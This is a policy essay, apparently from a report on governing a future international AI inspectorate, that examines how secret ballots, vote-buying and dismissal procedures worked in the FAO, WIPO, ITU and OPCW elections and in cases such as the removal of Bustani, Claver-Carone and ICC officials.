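Suppose superpower B offers a small state a $50 million loan for its vote. In an open vote, B can wait to see how the state votes before lending the money. In a secret ballot, the state can take the loan and vote for superpower A's candidate, and B will never find out. Threats fail too, because B doesn't know whom to punish. A sensible B would therefore offer less.

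This works only if the state cannot prove how it voted. A state that photographs its marked ballot has that proof and can collect its payment. Making photographs optional doesn't help, because once a few states send B theirs, B can treat every state that sends nothing as an opponent. Even a state that would prefer privacy then has to photograph its ballot.

Some acts are visible even if the ballot is perfectly secret. Everyone can see which delegations attend, so B can pay a government to stay away, which helps B most if the rule counts only votes cast. B can also pay a rival candidate's government to withdraw the nomination.

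### Phones in a basket

The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the UN agency for food and farming, ran into these problems when it elected a Director-General in 2019. Unnamed diplomats cited in The Diplomat's *Trouble at the UN* (2022) said China pressed developing countries for evidence of how they had voted. Western governments had already worried about electronic devices, and just before the vote the outgoing Director-General banned phones, cameras and smartwatches from the voting area. Delegates had to leave them in a basket at the entrance, according to FAO's *Procedimientos de votación de conformidad con el párrafo 10 del artículo XII* (2019). One delegate showed a ballot paper to the whole hall. The member states recorded this as a breach of secrecy but accepted the result (FAO, 2019).

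FAO's members then spent more than three years negotiating a code of conduct. The Diplomat reports that China and like-minded states opposed stricter rules and claimed a sovereign right to photograph their own ballots. But a state with that right can also be pressured to use it. The members had not agreed by 2021 and concluded their informal talks only in February 2023, according to FAO's *Projet de code de conduite volontaire sur les procédures de vote* (2023). FAO's *Draft Voluntary Code of Conduct for Voting procedures under Rule XII* (2023) is non-binding and says voters "should best leave" their phones outside, which is weaker than the 2019 ban. The instructions for the 2023 election, in FAO's *Secret ballot vote for the election of the Director-General* (2023), were firmer and had delegates hand over their phones on entering the voting area.

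Other agencies offer few safeguards to copy. FAO staff compared the rules of 12 organisations in a second paper titled *Procedimientos de votación de conformidad con el párrafo 10 del artículo XII* (2020). Nearly all used paper ballots. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, banned mobile phones during the vote for its head. The World Health Organization had tested two electronic systems and found neither secure enough. None of the 12 had a rule for what happens when somebody breaks secrecy.

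An AI treaty could void any ballot that the voter displays. That would deter delegates from holding up their papers, though they could still film them with a hidden camera. The rule would also let B pay one of A's supporters to void its own vote by displaying it, but B could get almost the same result by paying that state to stay away from the vote.

### Three contests

Between 2019 and 2022 the United States campaigned against a Chinese candidate twice and a Russian one once. The last column of the table shows how many of the winner's voters would have had to choose someone else for the winner to miss a majority.

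| Election | Electorate | Votes needed | Winner | Other candidates | Switches needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAO, June 2019 | All members; 191 voted | 96 | Qu Dongyu (China), 108 | Catherine Geslain-Lanéelle (France), 71; Davit Kirvalidze (Georgia), 12 | 13 |
| World Intellectual Property Organization, March 2020, final round | Committee of 83 | 42 | Daren Tang (Singapore), 55 | Wang Binying (China), 28 | 14 |
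| International Telecommunication Union, September 2022 | All members; 172 took part | 83 | Doreen Bogdan-Martin (United States), 139 | Rashid Ismailov (Russia), 25 | 57 |

Before the FAO vote, the United States circulated a paper stating that its main objective was "to beat the Chinese candidate". It urged members to support whichever of the other two was better placed in each round, according to *Chinese candidate takes FAO top job amid US concerns* (Chadwick, 2019). Qu won in the first round. His two opponents together received only 83 votes, so the split in the opposition probably didn't decide the election. France and the European Union also lobbied hard, and an FAO source told Chadwick that they had sent a large group of staff to Rome.

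The accusations against China are more serious. Chadwick cites an editorial in the journal *Nature* that mentioned reports of China using its Belt and Road investments to win votes. IANS's *China's powerplay on food* repeats allegations that China forgave a large debt to get an African country to withdraw its candidate and threatened poorer states that owed it money. Cameroon's candidate did withdraw, as did India's, according to Dawn. The allegations are plausible, and a buyer can verify that a candidate has withdrawn. But much of the evidence comes from rival governments, unnamed officials or second-hand reports, and because the ballot is secret, no one can count how many votes any pressure changed.

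Qu also had an ordinary source of support. The Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, had given him its "full endorsement", according to G77 & China's *Dr Qu Dongyu of China elected Director-General* (2019). Nearly every FAO member voted, yet he received only 108 votes, so roughly 20 or more members of the bloc must have voted for somebody else or spoiled their ballots. A secret ballot makes it as easy for a state to break with its own group as to deceive a superpower about its vote.

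### Did Qu serve China?

The accusation most relevant to an inspectorate comes from leaked documents described in The Diplomat. According to the documents, FAO's management blocked publication of an analysis that could have hurt China's interests as a buyer of corn before an expected rise in prices. If the account is accurate, FAO withheld information from its members to benefit China.

Qu also put off outside scrutiny. He had agreed that the UN's Joint Inspection Unit would review FAO in early 2020, but after the pandemic delayed the review, he asked the unit to wait until 2024. The inspectors suspended their work and reported the matter to the UN General Assembly. DW reports that Qu raised the number of Chinese directors from two to six. That isn't many for a country with a sixth of the world's people, though The Diplomat says Chinese officials held senior posts dealing with data, an area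 President Xi considers important.

Other evidence points the other way. The Diplomat describes Qu as professionally qualified and credits him with a management reform and a new climate strategy. Having a Chinese Director-General also did not give China control of FAO's member states. In 2022 they condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine and told the agency to monitor its effects on food supplies, although China had voted against holding the meeting. *The United Nations and China's Rise*, by the German aid organisation Welthungerhilfe, reports that the right to food lost prominence under Qu but warns that legitimate national influence is hard to tell from power politics.

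The record gives more support to a suspicion of favouritism than to a claim that Beijing ran the agency. China also had only one vote on Qu's second term, which he won in 2023. If he favoured China, loyalty or his prospects at home are a more likely reason than fear of losing an election. Neither a secret nor an open ballot removes those motives when a superpower's own official gets the job. A treaty could exclude American and Chinese citizens from the post, as IAEA members have in effect excluded citizens of the nuclear-armed great powers since 1961.

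### The patent contest of 2020

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) deals with patents, trademarks and copyright. A committee of 83 member states nominates its Director General, and the full membership appoints the nominee. Five of the ten candidates remained when the committee met on 4 March 2020. Tang led the first round with 37 votes, according to IPWatchdog (2020). Peru's candidate came last and dropped out, Colombia's and Ghana's withdrew, and Tang won the final round (WIPO (2020)). The other member states had little further say, since the chair circulated the nomination in writing and it took effect when nobody objected within seven days, according to WIPO.

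Qu's victory had come as a nasty shock to the United States, which then lobbied hard against Wang, Richard Gowan told Radio Free Asia (*China's Bid For WIPO Fails*). Washington also appointed a special envoy, Mark Lambert, to counter Chinese influence at the UN. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said his government was following the vote "very, very closely" (Malay Mail (2020)). China's ambassador complained of an "attack" on a competent civil servant, according to The Diplomat (2020). These sources document an intense campaign, but not payments or threats to particular states.

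There is little sign that Tang has favored the United States since. In 2024, WIPO's members agreed on a treaty about patents based on genetic resources. Developing countries had wanted the treaty for decades, and the United States had long resisted its central requirement. This is only modest evidence of Tang's independence, because the member states made the decision.

China's candidate won at FAO and lost at WIPO within nine months, both times by secret ballot. WIPO's electorate was less than half as large, American lobbying was heavier there, and many governments shared Washington's complaints about Chinese theft of technology. Two elections are too few to tell which of these differences changed the result. Neither superpower could count on winning, though, and the losing country stayed in the organisation each time.

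### The telecommunication union in 2022 and 2026

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) coordinates radio frequencies and technical standards. Houlin Zhao of China had led it for nearly eight years when members voted on his successor in September 2022. Bogdan-Martin, an American who headed one of its bureaus, stood against Ismailov, a Russian. The ITU's *Election results* (2022) lists 172 participating states and a required majority of 83, just over half of the 164 votes for the two candidates. The other eight ballots were presumably blank or invalid.

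6GWorld's *Doreen Bogdan-Martin Wins ITU Election to Become First Female Secretary-General* describes a strong American push before the vote. Industry officials expected Bogdan-Martin to win, but by a smaller margin, according to Communications Daily's *American Bogdan-Martin Elected as First Woman to Lead ITU* (2022). Russia had invaded Ukraine seven months earlier, which probably lost her Russian opponent, Rashid Ismailov, votes that lobbying could not have won back. The result is therefore a poor guide to how an American would do against a strong Chinese candidate.

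Members re-elected Bogdan-Martin in Doha on 12 November 2026 with 164 of 173 votes, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026). ABC Color's *La estadounidense Bogdan-Martin, reelegida al frente de la UIT* (2026) reported that she was the only candidate. Because the ballot was secret, it does not show which nine voting states did not support her. Such a large vote suggests that few governments think she serves Washington, but the evidence is weak because she ran unopposed.

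The contest for her deputy was harder to settle. Candidates from Bahrain, Brazil and the Bahamas competed, but none won a majority in two ballots that day, and members scheduled a third for the next. A large electorate can at least hold ballots quickly, so its members can find out that they are divided without months of private consultation.

### Broken promises and bought votes

Candidates for UN posts expect some governments to lie to them. In 1996 Australia lost an election for a temporary seat on the Security Council after receiving fewer votes than it had been promised, and its ambassador, Richard Butler, complained bitterly about the liars. About 15 per cent of the pledges Japan had counted on for Amano at the IAEA in March 2009 failed, which gives a rough rate of broken promises.

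At that rate, a superpower has to collect more pledges than the votes it needs. Suppose a candidate needs eight votes in a council of 15, each pledge independently has an 85 per cent chance of holding, and every state without a pledge votes against. The candidate then has a 27 per cent chance of winning with eight pledges and an 82 per cent chance with ten. The two extra pledges cost money, but a superpower could afford them.

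Better evidence on payment comes from public votes. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rose by 59 per cent when it took a temporary seat on the Security Council, and rose further in years of important diplomatic events. Council members vote on resolutions publicly, so a donor can check how a recipient voted. The study does not prove that aid changed particular votes, and it does not measure what donors would pay for secret ones.

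In theory, a buyer can win an open vote for almost nothing. Ernesto Dal Bó, another economist, showed in 2007 how a buyer can exploit each voter's doubt about whether its vote will matter. Suppose each of 15 states would suffer $10 million of harm under B's candidate, who needs eight votes. B promises $11 million to any state whose yes vote proves decisive and $1 to any other state that votes yes. A state then gains $1 million by voting yes if its vote decides the result, and $1 if it doesn't. All 15 therefore vote yes, no single vote is decisive, and B pays $15. Real governments would notice the trick and could agree to refuse, but a secret ballot defeats it more reliably because B can't tell who voted yes in a close result.

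### Governments that hide behind the ballot

Secret ballots also hide a government's vote from its own citizens. If a minister trades the country's vote for a loan, or votes for a candidate whom parliament opposes, nobody at home can prove it. States that block a candidate can also avoid blame, as the permanent members do in the Security Council's straw polls.

Defenders of secret ballots usually reply that a superpower can see any voting record that a parliament can. This is persuasive for small states, because open voting would expose them to far more pressure from abroad than scrutiny at home. Few voters anywhere care who runs an international agency, while a superpower that lost an important election could restrict a country's supply of chips within weeks.

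The reply works less well for the superpowers, which don't need protection. A treaty could require the United States and China to vote openly while other states voted in secret. Each would then have to defend its opposition to a candidate, and B would still not know how the small states had voted. The superpowers might reject the unequal treatment, and a superpower could still ask allies to block a candidate while it publicly abstained.

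### An electorate of 150 or one of 15

A larger electorate is harder to bribe, partly because a candidate needs more votes to win. A simple majority is eight votes in a council of 15 and 76 in an assembly of 151. Secrecy also protects the assembly better. B can't pay for individual votes in a secret ballot, but it can promise rewards that depend on the result, such as $100 million to a state if B's candidate wins. The promise's influence on that state depends on how likely the state's vote is to be decisive.

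If the other members vote as if by coin toss, one vote decides the result 20.9 per cent of the time in the council and about 6.5 per cent in the assembly. The promise is therefore worth $20.9 million to a council member that votes yes and $6.5 million to an assembly member that does so. To give 76 states the same incentive as eight council members, B would have to promise roughly $24 billion instead of $800 million. These totals exaggerate the difference, because B would already have supporters in both bodies and would need to buy only the last few votes. The assembly also contains many very small states whose support may be cheap, while a council is likely to include more large ones.

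Secrecy is also harder to keep in a small group. If a candidate wins all 15 votes, everyone knows how everyone voted. After a vote of 13 to 2, diplomats can often guess who the two were. Even on the IAEA's 35-member board, Japan worked out who most of Amano's opponents were. Nobody could reconstruct the vote of 108 states at FAO with similar confidence.

The assembly's disadvantage is that it is more likely than the council to elect someone the superpowers won't work with. Under a simple majority rule, a candidate they both oppose needs eight of the other 13 members in the council (62 per cent), but 76 of the other 149 in the assembly (51 per cent). Under a two-thirds rule, the shares are 77 and 68 per cent. A council can also spend weeks finding out what Washington and Beijing would accept, which is difficult with 151 delegations. At FAO, a majority elected Qu despite opposition from the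 United States and the European Union, which could tolerate the result because FAO doesn't inspect their military contractors.

One way to combine the two is for the council to nominate two candidates and the assembly to choose between them by secret ballot. WIPO's committee, by contrast, sends the full membership only one name. A superpower with enough support in the council could keep out a candidate it found intolerable, but would find it expensive to buy enough assembly votes to decide the final choice. The council would have to make sure that both candidates were serious, because a superpower could otherwise pair its favourite with somebody nobody would elect.

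## Removal by vote, and second terms refused

The OPCW's member states dismissed their first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, on 22 April 2002. The United States had proposed the dismissal and paid 22 per cent of the budget, and because the vote was by roll call, it could see how every government voted. Bustani appears to be the only head of an international weapons inspectorate whom member states have voted out.

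### The complaints against Bustani

Members had elected Bustani by acclamation in 1997 and re-elected him the same way in 2000, a year early and with American support. The first quarrels were about money. In February and April 2001 Britain and other large contributors complained to him about cuts to inspections and weak financial controls, according to a minister's answer of 21 May in Hansard (2002). *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reported that in January 2002 the United States began asking Brazil to arrange his departure, with help from Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea. Brazil refused, and on 28 February American officials asked Bustani himself to resign.

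In a paper of 1 March, they accused him of mismanaging the finances, undermining the Executive Council and threatening punitive inspections in five states that had complained to him. His attempt to remove his Australian deputy, John Gee, was the last straw, an American official told Brugger.

Bustani answered with letters to foreign ministers and a 61-paragraph rebuttal, collected in OPCW's *Information Relevant to Item 3 of the Provisional Agenda* (2002). He blamed the fall in inspections on small budgets and late payments, and noted that the United States owed €1.6 million. Auditors had found no mismanagement, and every chief financial officer had been an American nominated by Washington. He also said he could not aim inspections at anyone, because each inspection plan needed four signatures. An AI treaty could copy that rule, which would make it harder for a director to favour a superpower's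 rival and for the superpower to claim that the director had done so.

Some of the complaints about Bustani had substance. Several officials and delegates told The Christian Science Monitor that he was secretive and abrasive (*US diplomatic might irks nations*). Trevor Findlay, who headed a London research centre on treaty verification, called the American campaign "ham fisted" but also criticised the OPCW's management, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002).

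Bustani and the United States also disagreed over Iraq, which had kept UN weapons inspectors out since 1998. Bustani wanted Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, and he suggested to the Security Council that OPCW inspectors might break the deadlock. He said a UN resolution had already called on Iraq to join. The Americans objected that he was interfering in the Security Council's business. An American official called it "silly" to think Washington wanted him gone to clear the way for an invasion.

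The suspicion is reasonable because the United States invaded Iraq eleven months later, but the documents from 2002 don't settle it. Iraq was one of about thirty American complaints. Bustani gave it a single paragraph in his rebuttal, though he put it first in his list of the errors alleged against him, in OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002).

### One motion fails and another passes

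In March the United States asked the Executive Council to call on Bustani to resign. Seventeen members voted for the motion, five voted against, 18 abstained and one was absent. The council decides matters of substance by two-thirds of all its members, so the motion needed 28 votes out of 41. Dawn and Bustani's letters record that it failed, but Disarmament Diplomacy reported it as carried, probably because more members voted for it than against.

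The United States then turned to the conference of all member states, which can meet in special session if a third of the members, then 49 of 145, support the request. The session opened on 21 April, and the members voted after the compulsory 24 hours of seeking consensus.

The table uses the roll call in OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002). The table's last column covers the 41 governments then on the Executive Council, as listed in OPCW's *Report of the Executive Council on the Performance of Its Activities* (2002).

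| | Executive Council, March | Whole conference, April | The council's 41 members in the April vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 17 | 48 | 18 |
| Against | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Abstaining | 18 | 43 | 16 |
| Absent or not in the roll call | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| Votes needed | 28 (two-thirds of all members) | 37 (two-thirds of yes and no votes) | – |

A month of lobbying had hardly changed the totals among the 41 council members. Only 18 of them voted for the motion, so it would have failed in the council again. It passed in the conference because abstentions do not count there. The 48 governments that supported dismissal were 87 per cent of the 55 that voted for or against, but only 49 per cent of the 98 that voted or abstained, and a third of the OPCW's membership.

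On 2 April Bustani wrote to foreign ministers, warning that abstentions would help the motion and that governments that wanted him to stay had to vote no. If 18 of the 43 abstainers had voted no, he would have kept his job. Some may have misunderstood the rule, since even his own assistant told reporters a week after the letter that dismissal required two-thirds of the whole membership. Others probably did not want to condemn him or to anger Washington in an open vote. France was the only European Union member to abstain, and no Latin American government voted for dismissal.

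Money probably influenced the result too, though how much is unclear. An OPCW official told Brugger that the United States had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. Bustani put the outstanding sum for the year at six million euros. Brazilian newspapers alleged that the United States had also paid other states' arrears so that they could vote, which the State Department denied. Thirteen of the 113 states registered for the session, including Moldova, a co-sponsor of the motion, are missing from the roll call, presumably because they owed too much or lacked valid credentials.

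### What the Convention leaves out

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* forbids member states from trying to influence the Director-General and has no clause on dismissal. The OPCW's legal adviser therefore concluded that members could not end a Director-General's term early (*Note by the Director-General Forwarding the Legal Adviser's Opinion*, OPCW, 2002). The adviser worked under Bustani, but Russia's foreign ministry read the Convention the same way.

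The United States relied on a general clause that lets the conference decide any matter within the Convention's scope. The only ground in its motion, printed in OPCW's *Draft Decision Under Item Three of the Provisional Agenda* (2002), was a "lack of confidence" in Bustani. Mahley (2002) presented the American case in *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties* and declined to detail particular failings. Bustani had offered to submit to an independent inquiry, but the United States had rejected the offer.

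This reading of the general clause made dismissal easier than appointment. Appointing a Director-General takes a recommendation from the council, which requires 28 council votes, and then a decision of the conference, whereas dismissing Bustani took only a decision of the conference. If the Convention had required both steps for dismissal too, the council's vote in March would have prevented his removal. An international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful in 2003, after he had been replaced.

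Finding a successor took three months, during which Gee, the deputy whom Bustani had tried to remove, ran the organisation. The conference had asked for a recommendation by 10 June, but the council was still appealing for candidates at the end of May, according to the Acronym Institute (2002). On 25 July the conference appointed Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina by acclamation. The same day it adopted OPCW's *Terms of Appointment of the Director-General* (2002), which let him resign on six months' notice but did not cover dismissal. Members reused those terms for his second appointment in 2005, again without adding a dismissal provision.

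### Claver-Carone and the outside investigation

In September 2022, the governors of the Inter-American Development Bank voted to dismiss its president, Mauricio Claver-Carone, after its executive directors unanimously recommended it. Donald Trump's government had secured his election two years earlier. An anonymous complaint had accused him of a relationship with a senior aide. The bank hired an American law firm, which found evidence of the relationship and reported that he had raised the aide's pay by more than 40 per cent and had not fully cooperated with the investigation.

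Claver-Carone denied the relationship and called the evidence fabricated. He also objected that nobody had let him read the final report, respond to its conclusions or correct errors before the directors voted. If that is true, the bank did not give him a proper hearing, though it did give him an investigation, which the United States had refused Bustani. He also argued that the decision was politically motivated. Several governments had opposed his election, and Joe Biden's government, which had no reason to protect a Trump nominee, supported his dismissal.

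Politics may have made governments more willing to act, but they had a specific charge and findings from outside the bank, which makes this the better precedent for an AI inspectorate. If a director is accused of passing a company's secrets to a rival state, neither superpower should choose the investigators alone, and the director should see their report before anyone votes.

The bank's governors can remove a president by majority vote, so the United States, with 30 per cent of the votes, could not have blocked Claver-Carone's removal on its own even if it had wanted to. If the bank had required a three-quarters vote, as the AIIB does, the United States could have kept him in office whatever the investigators found.

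### Three disputes over another term

The United States has also tried to get rid of heads by refusing them another term.

| Head | How members decided | What the United States needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boutros Boutros-Ghali, United Nations, 1996 | Nine of 15 Security Council votes and no veto | Its own vote | 14 to 1 in his favour, and a US veto |
| Robert Watson, Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, 2002 | Secret ballot, one vote per government | A rival who could win a majority | Rajendra Pachauri of India won by 76 votes to 49, with seven for a third candidate |
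| Mohamed ElBaradei, IAEA, 2005 | Two-thirds of a board of 35 | 12 votes against, if everyone voted | The board reappointed him by consensus |

Boutros-Ghali, an Egyptian, had quarrelled with Washington over Bosnia and Somalia, and had become a target in the 1996 American presidential campaign. The other 14 Security Council members voted for him in November but could not override the American veto. But the United States could not choose his replacement alone, because France also had a veto and at first resisted Washington's preferred candidate, Kofi Annan of Ghana. The Council agreed on Annan in December, less than three weeks before Boutros-Ghali's term ended.

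Watson, an American, chaired the UN's panel of climate scientists. In February 2001 the oil company ExxonMobil asked the White House in a memo whether the United States could have him replaced. The American government did not renominate him and backed Pachauri. It had no veto, so it needed a majority, and many developing countries had their own reason to want a chair from a developing country. American pressure may therefore have made little difference. Pachauri was no quieter as chair and went on to press governments to cut emissions.

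ElBaradei had disputed American claims about Iraq's nuclear programme before the invasion, and the United States thought him too soft on Iran. It argued that no head of an international agency should serve more than two terms and looked for someone to stand against him, but nobody did. In June 2005 it gave up and joined the consensus.

His case is the most encouraging of the three for an AI inspectorate, because he had contradicted a superpower on a question of war and kept his post. But it was not a strict test of the two-thirds rule. Washington could not find the 12 opponents it needed, the same number that stopped Amano in March 2009. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and had little wish to lose the IAEA's head during the talks. A superpower with the same complaint and a few more allies it could depend on might have succeeded.

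### Silent, at will or for stated causes

Founding treaties handle removal in three main ways.

| Treaty | Bodies | Who can remove the head | Grounds required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | OPCW, IAEA, United Nations | Disputed | Disputed |
| At will | IMF, World Bank, regional development banks; MIRI's draft | The board, governors or council | None |
| For stated causes | International Criminal Court, for its prosecutor | More than half of all member states, by secret ballot | Serious misconduct, serious breach of duty or inability to do the job |

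Removal at will may suit a bank, but an inspector's position is closer to that of the court's prosecutor, who can bring charges against the citizens of powerful states.

A list of causes for removal binds governments only loosely, because they judge for themselves whether the head's conduct fits it. A superpower could call an unwelcome visit to a data centre a serious breach of duty. It would still have to name the visit and explain what was wrong with it, which the United States did not have to do in its motion against Bustani. Douglas Scott, the head of a Canadian group that studied disarmament treaties, reviewed the American complaints for the delegates in 2002. In remarks quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy, he said that none alleged corruption, defiance of the members' instructions or an abuse of legal powers, grounds he thought could justify a dismissal.

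A treaty without a removal clause gives nobody an express power to remove the director, but it can still leave the director exposed, as the Bustani case shows. Once enough governments wanted him out, they removed him under the ordinary voting rule, which settled the dispute over whether they had the power to do so. No clause required them to state a charge, hear a defence or calculate the majority from the whole membership.

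If a body works by consensus and its rules do not say how to remove a director, a single member could block a dismissal. A director who had sold secrets to one member could stay until the end of the term, because that member would object to every proposal for dismissal. The UN Charter has a similar weakness, since an attempt to remove a Secretary-General would probably go through the Security Council, where one permanent member could veto it.

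### Does an inspectorate need a quick way to dismiss its director?

If the director of an AI inspectorate leaked a company's secrets or tipped off one superpower before an inspection, the other superpower would want the director removed within days, and it might refuse to join a body that could not do so. Britain gave a more general justification for easy removal when it explained its vote against Bustani. The Foreign Office minister Ben Bradshaw said in Hansard (2002) that a head who had lost the confidence of a significant number of council members should make way for someone all members could trust. Governments will often deny access to an inspector they no longer trust.

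The British argument is open to abuse, because a large contributor can announce that it has lost confidence, withhold its money and then cite the resulting crisis as proof that the head must go. In March 2002 fewer than half of the council's members had supported the call for Bustani to resign.

The cases above give little support to the argument from speed either. Nobody in them lost a post for leaking an inspectorate's secrets. The vote on Bustani came 31 days after his opponents requested a special session, and the investigation of Claver-Carone took months. A director can copy a file in a minute, so no dismissal procedure would be fast enough to protect it. Restricting what the director can see and recording who opens each file would protect secrets better.

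Haste can also backfire. Early in his first term, Bustani dismissed an employee for breaching the OPCW's confidentiality rules. By his account in papers the OPCW circulated, the decision was right in substance, but the organisation lost the resulting lawsuit because it had not followed proper procedure. It was the most expensive staff case of his tenure up to then.

A treaty could separate suspension from dismissal. The executive council might suspend a director for up to 60 days on a specific written charge while outside investigators examined it and a deputy took over. Dismissal would then require a finding of misconduct and a two-thirds vote of all members, making it harder than appointment, for the reasons the Venice Commission gave. A superpower could abuse suspension to sideline the director when inspections would be inconvenient, so inspections already planned should go ahead and the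 deputy should not be a citizen of that superpower.

### Heads who left before a vote

The Bustani and Claver-Carone votes took place only because both men refused to resign. Bustani told the special session that his critics had been willing to give him a dignified departure, with praise for his achievements, if he left quietly. If he had accepted, the OPCW's records would show an ordinary resignation. Paul Wolfowitz, an American president of the World Bank, announced his resignation in May 2007 after a panel of the bank's directors found that he had broken its rules in arranging a pay rise for his partner, so the directors never had to vote on dismissing him.

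A director can also keep the post by giving a powerful member what it wants. Mahley told the conference that on 5 April 2002 the United States received a document offering, on Bustani's behalf, to let it choose his next deputy if it dropped the special session. In OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), Bustani called the claim slanderous, and it is unclear who was telling the truth. If the offer was real, the threat of dismissal nearly gave the United States a senior post in the inspectorate without a vote. If the United States had accepted in private, outsiders would have seen only a routine appointment and a Director-General who finished his term.

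The votes on record therefore come from heads who resisted, and we can learn little from them about how often a threat alone was enough. ElBaradei's victory is limited evidence for the same reason. One stubborn Director General survived American opposition, but a more cautious one would have avoided the quarrel over Iraq and won a third term without dispute. Counting dismissals would make a body with a compliant director look better protected than the OPCW was in 2002.

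## Removal by a court or after a judicial finding

Nearly three months after the OPCW's members dismissed him, Bustani sued the organisation at the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO). This court in Geneva hears employment disputes from dozens of international bodies.

### What Bustani won

According to the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, Bustani asked the judges to annul his dismissal and award him his pay for the three years and three weeks left of his term, but he did not ask for his job back. He also claimed one million euros for injury and promised to give that money to the OPCW's programme of aid to developing countries.

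The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no power to hear the case, because the organisation had accepted its jurisdiction only for "staff members" and the Director-General was their superior. It also argued that Bustani's dismissal was a political decision by its highest body, not an administrative one. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the Director-General was an international civil servant like the inspectors and other staff, because the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids all of them to take instructions from governments. It also held that ending one person's appointment early is an administrative decision, whoever takes it and whatever the political motive. Staff normally have to go through an internal appeal first, but the judges let Bustani come to them directly because his appeal would have gone to a board set up under his own authority, with his successor making the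 final decision.

The judges accepted some of the OPCW's case. The members had convened the special session correctly, and the conference did have broad powers over the secretariat. But the judges found its reason for dismissing Bustani, a lack of confidence, "extremely vague". They reasoned that if members could end a term whenever they liked, officials would be exposed to pressure and political change. Grave misconduct might exceptionally justify a dismissal, but only after the accused had been able to present a defence before "an independent and impartial body", and Bustani had been given no such hearing.

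The tribunal awarded him his pay up to 12 May 2005, less what the OPCW had already paid him on his departure, plus €5,000 in costs and €50,000 for the injury, a twentieth of what he had claimed. It announced this in July 2003, almost 15 months after the vote. The OPCW had to pay the award. The United States funded 22 per cent of the OPCW's budget, so its share of the €50,000 would have been €11,000, a small sum for a superpower that wants to remove an inspector.

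*Casenote: The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT* points out that the head of an organisation is more than an employee. Back pay compensates the head for personal losses, but not the other members for losing an inspector they had elected. An AI treaty that relied on a court of this kind would have to forbid states to appoint a successor until the judges had ruled. The director's contract should also name the court, as the contract of UNESCO's head did in 1999, to avoid disputes over jurisdiction.

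### Posts that only the Court of Justice can take away

In the European Union, a court decides whether to remove the holders of a few posts. National leaders appoint the six members of the European Central Bank's executive board to a single eight-year term but cannot dismiss them. If a member is no longer fit for the post or has committed serious misconduct, the executive board or the bank's larger governing council can apply to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which may order the member to retire.

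The European Chief Prosecutor, who pursues fraud against the EU budget, has much the same protection. The European Parliament, the Council (the member governments) or the Commission can apply to the court, which may dismiss the prosecutor for serious misconduct or inability to do the job. The first holder, Laura Codruța Kövesi, lacked this protection in her earlier job as Romania's chief anti-corruption prosecutor. Romania dismissed her in 2018, and two years later the European Court of Human Rights ruled that she had been denied a proper way to challenge the dismissal in court.

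| Post | Who can start a removal | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Executive board, European Central Bank | The bank's governing council or executive board | Court of Justice |
| European Chief Prosecutor | Parliament, Council or Commission | Court of Justice |
| Governor of a national central bank in the euro area | National authorities | National authorities, but the Court of Justice can annul the decision |
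| Judge, International Criminal Court | Two-thirds of the other judges | Two-thirds of all member states, by secret ballot |
| Prosecutor, International Criminal Court | The states' executive committee refers the case | More than half of all member states, by secret ballot |

The Court of Justice appears never to have removed anyone from the first two posts, but its ruling on the suspension of a central bank governor shows how closely judges may examine an accusation. On 19 February 2018, Latvia's anti-corruption office barred the governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from performing his duties while it investigated him for bribery. De Bandt's *The Court of Justice annuls the suspension of a central bank governor* (2019) explains that the European Central Bank's statute lets a governor challenge a dismissal at the Court of Justice. Both Rimšēvičs and the European Central Bank brought challenges there.

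The judges held that even a temporary ban on doing the job counts as relieving a governor from office, according to The Baltic Times' *European Court of Justice annuls decision suspending Bank of Latvia president Rimsevics* (2019). Otherwise a government could sideline a governor for years without ever dismissing him. They left the question of guilt to the Latvian criminal courts and asked only whether Latvia had shown enough evidence to suggest serious misconduct. It had not, and they annulled the ban, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court annuls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank* (2019) announced. Smits notes in *A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice* that an official in this position would normally have to start in a national court.

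The judgment came 53 weeks after the suspension. Latvia lost the case, but it had kept the governor out of office for most of that time.

In an AI inspectorate, removal by a court would avoid the trade-off in setting a voting threshold, where a low threshold lets a majority dismiss an honest director and a high one lets a superpower with a few partners save a captured director. States would instead fight over who may bring a case and who appoints the judges. The EU could settle this easily because its members had already accepted the Court of Justice for nearly everything else. The United States and China have no such court in common. Neither accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice or has joined the International Criminal Court.

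### How the ICC removes a judge or a prosecutor

At the ICC, which tries people for genocide, war crimes and similar offences, member states make the final decision on removal. Article 46 of its founding treaty, reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, sets the same grounds for removing judges and the prosecutor, such as serious misconduct. Before the states vote, somebody must establish the facts, and the accused has a right to present evidence.

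The ICC has 125 members, so removing its prosecutor takes 63 votes, while removing a judge takes 84 and a recommendation from the other judges. The prosecutor, who decides which leaders to pursue, therefore has less protection than the judges who review those decisions. The head of an AI verification body would also choose whom to investigate, so drafters who borrow from the ICC should use its rules for judges.

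### The proceedings against Karim Khan

Nobody had used these rules against a chief prosecutor until a member of Karim Khan's staff accused him of sexual misconduct, which he denies. The allegations became public in late 2024, a few months after Khan had requested an arrest warrant for Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu. *Process on trial* (Mwende, 2026) describes what followed. The woman did not want to deal with the court's own watchdog, so the president of the Assembly of States Parties, the meeting of all members, brought in the UN's internal investigators. They gathered more than 5,000 pages of material in 13 months and wrote a 150-page report. Khan went on leave in May 2025, and his two deputies took over.

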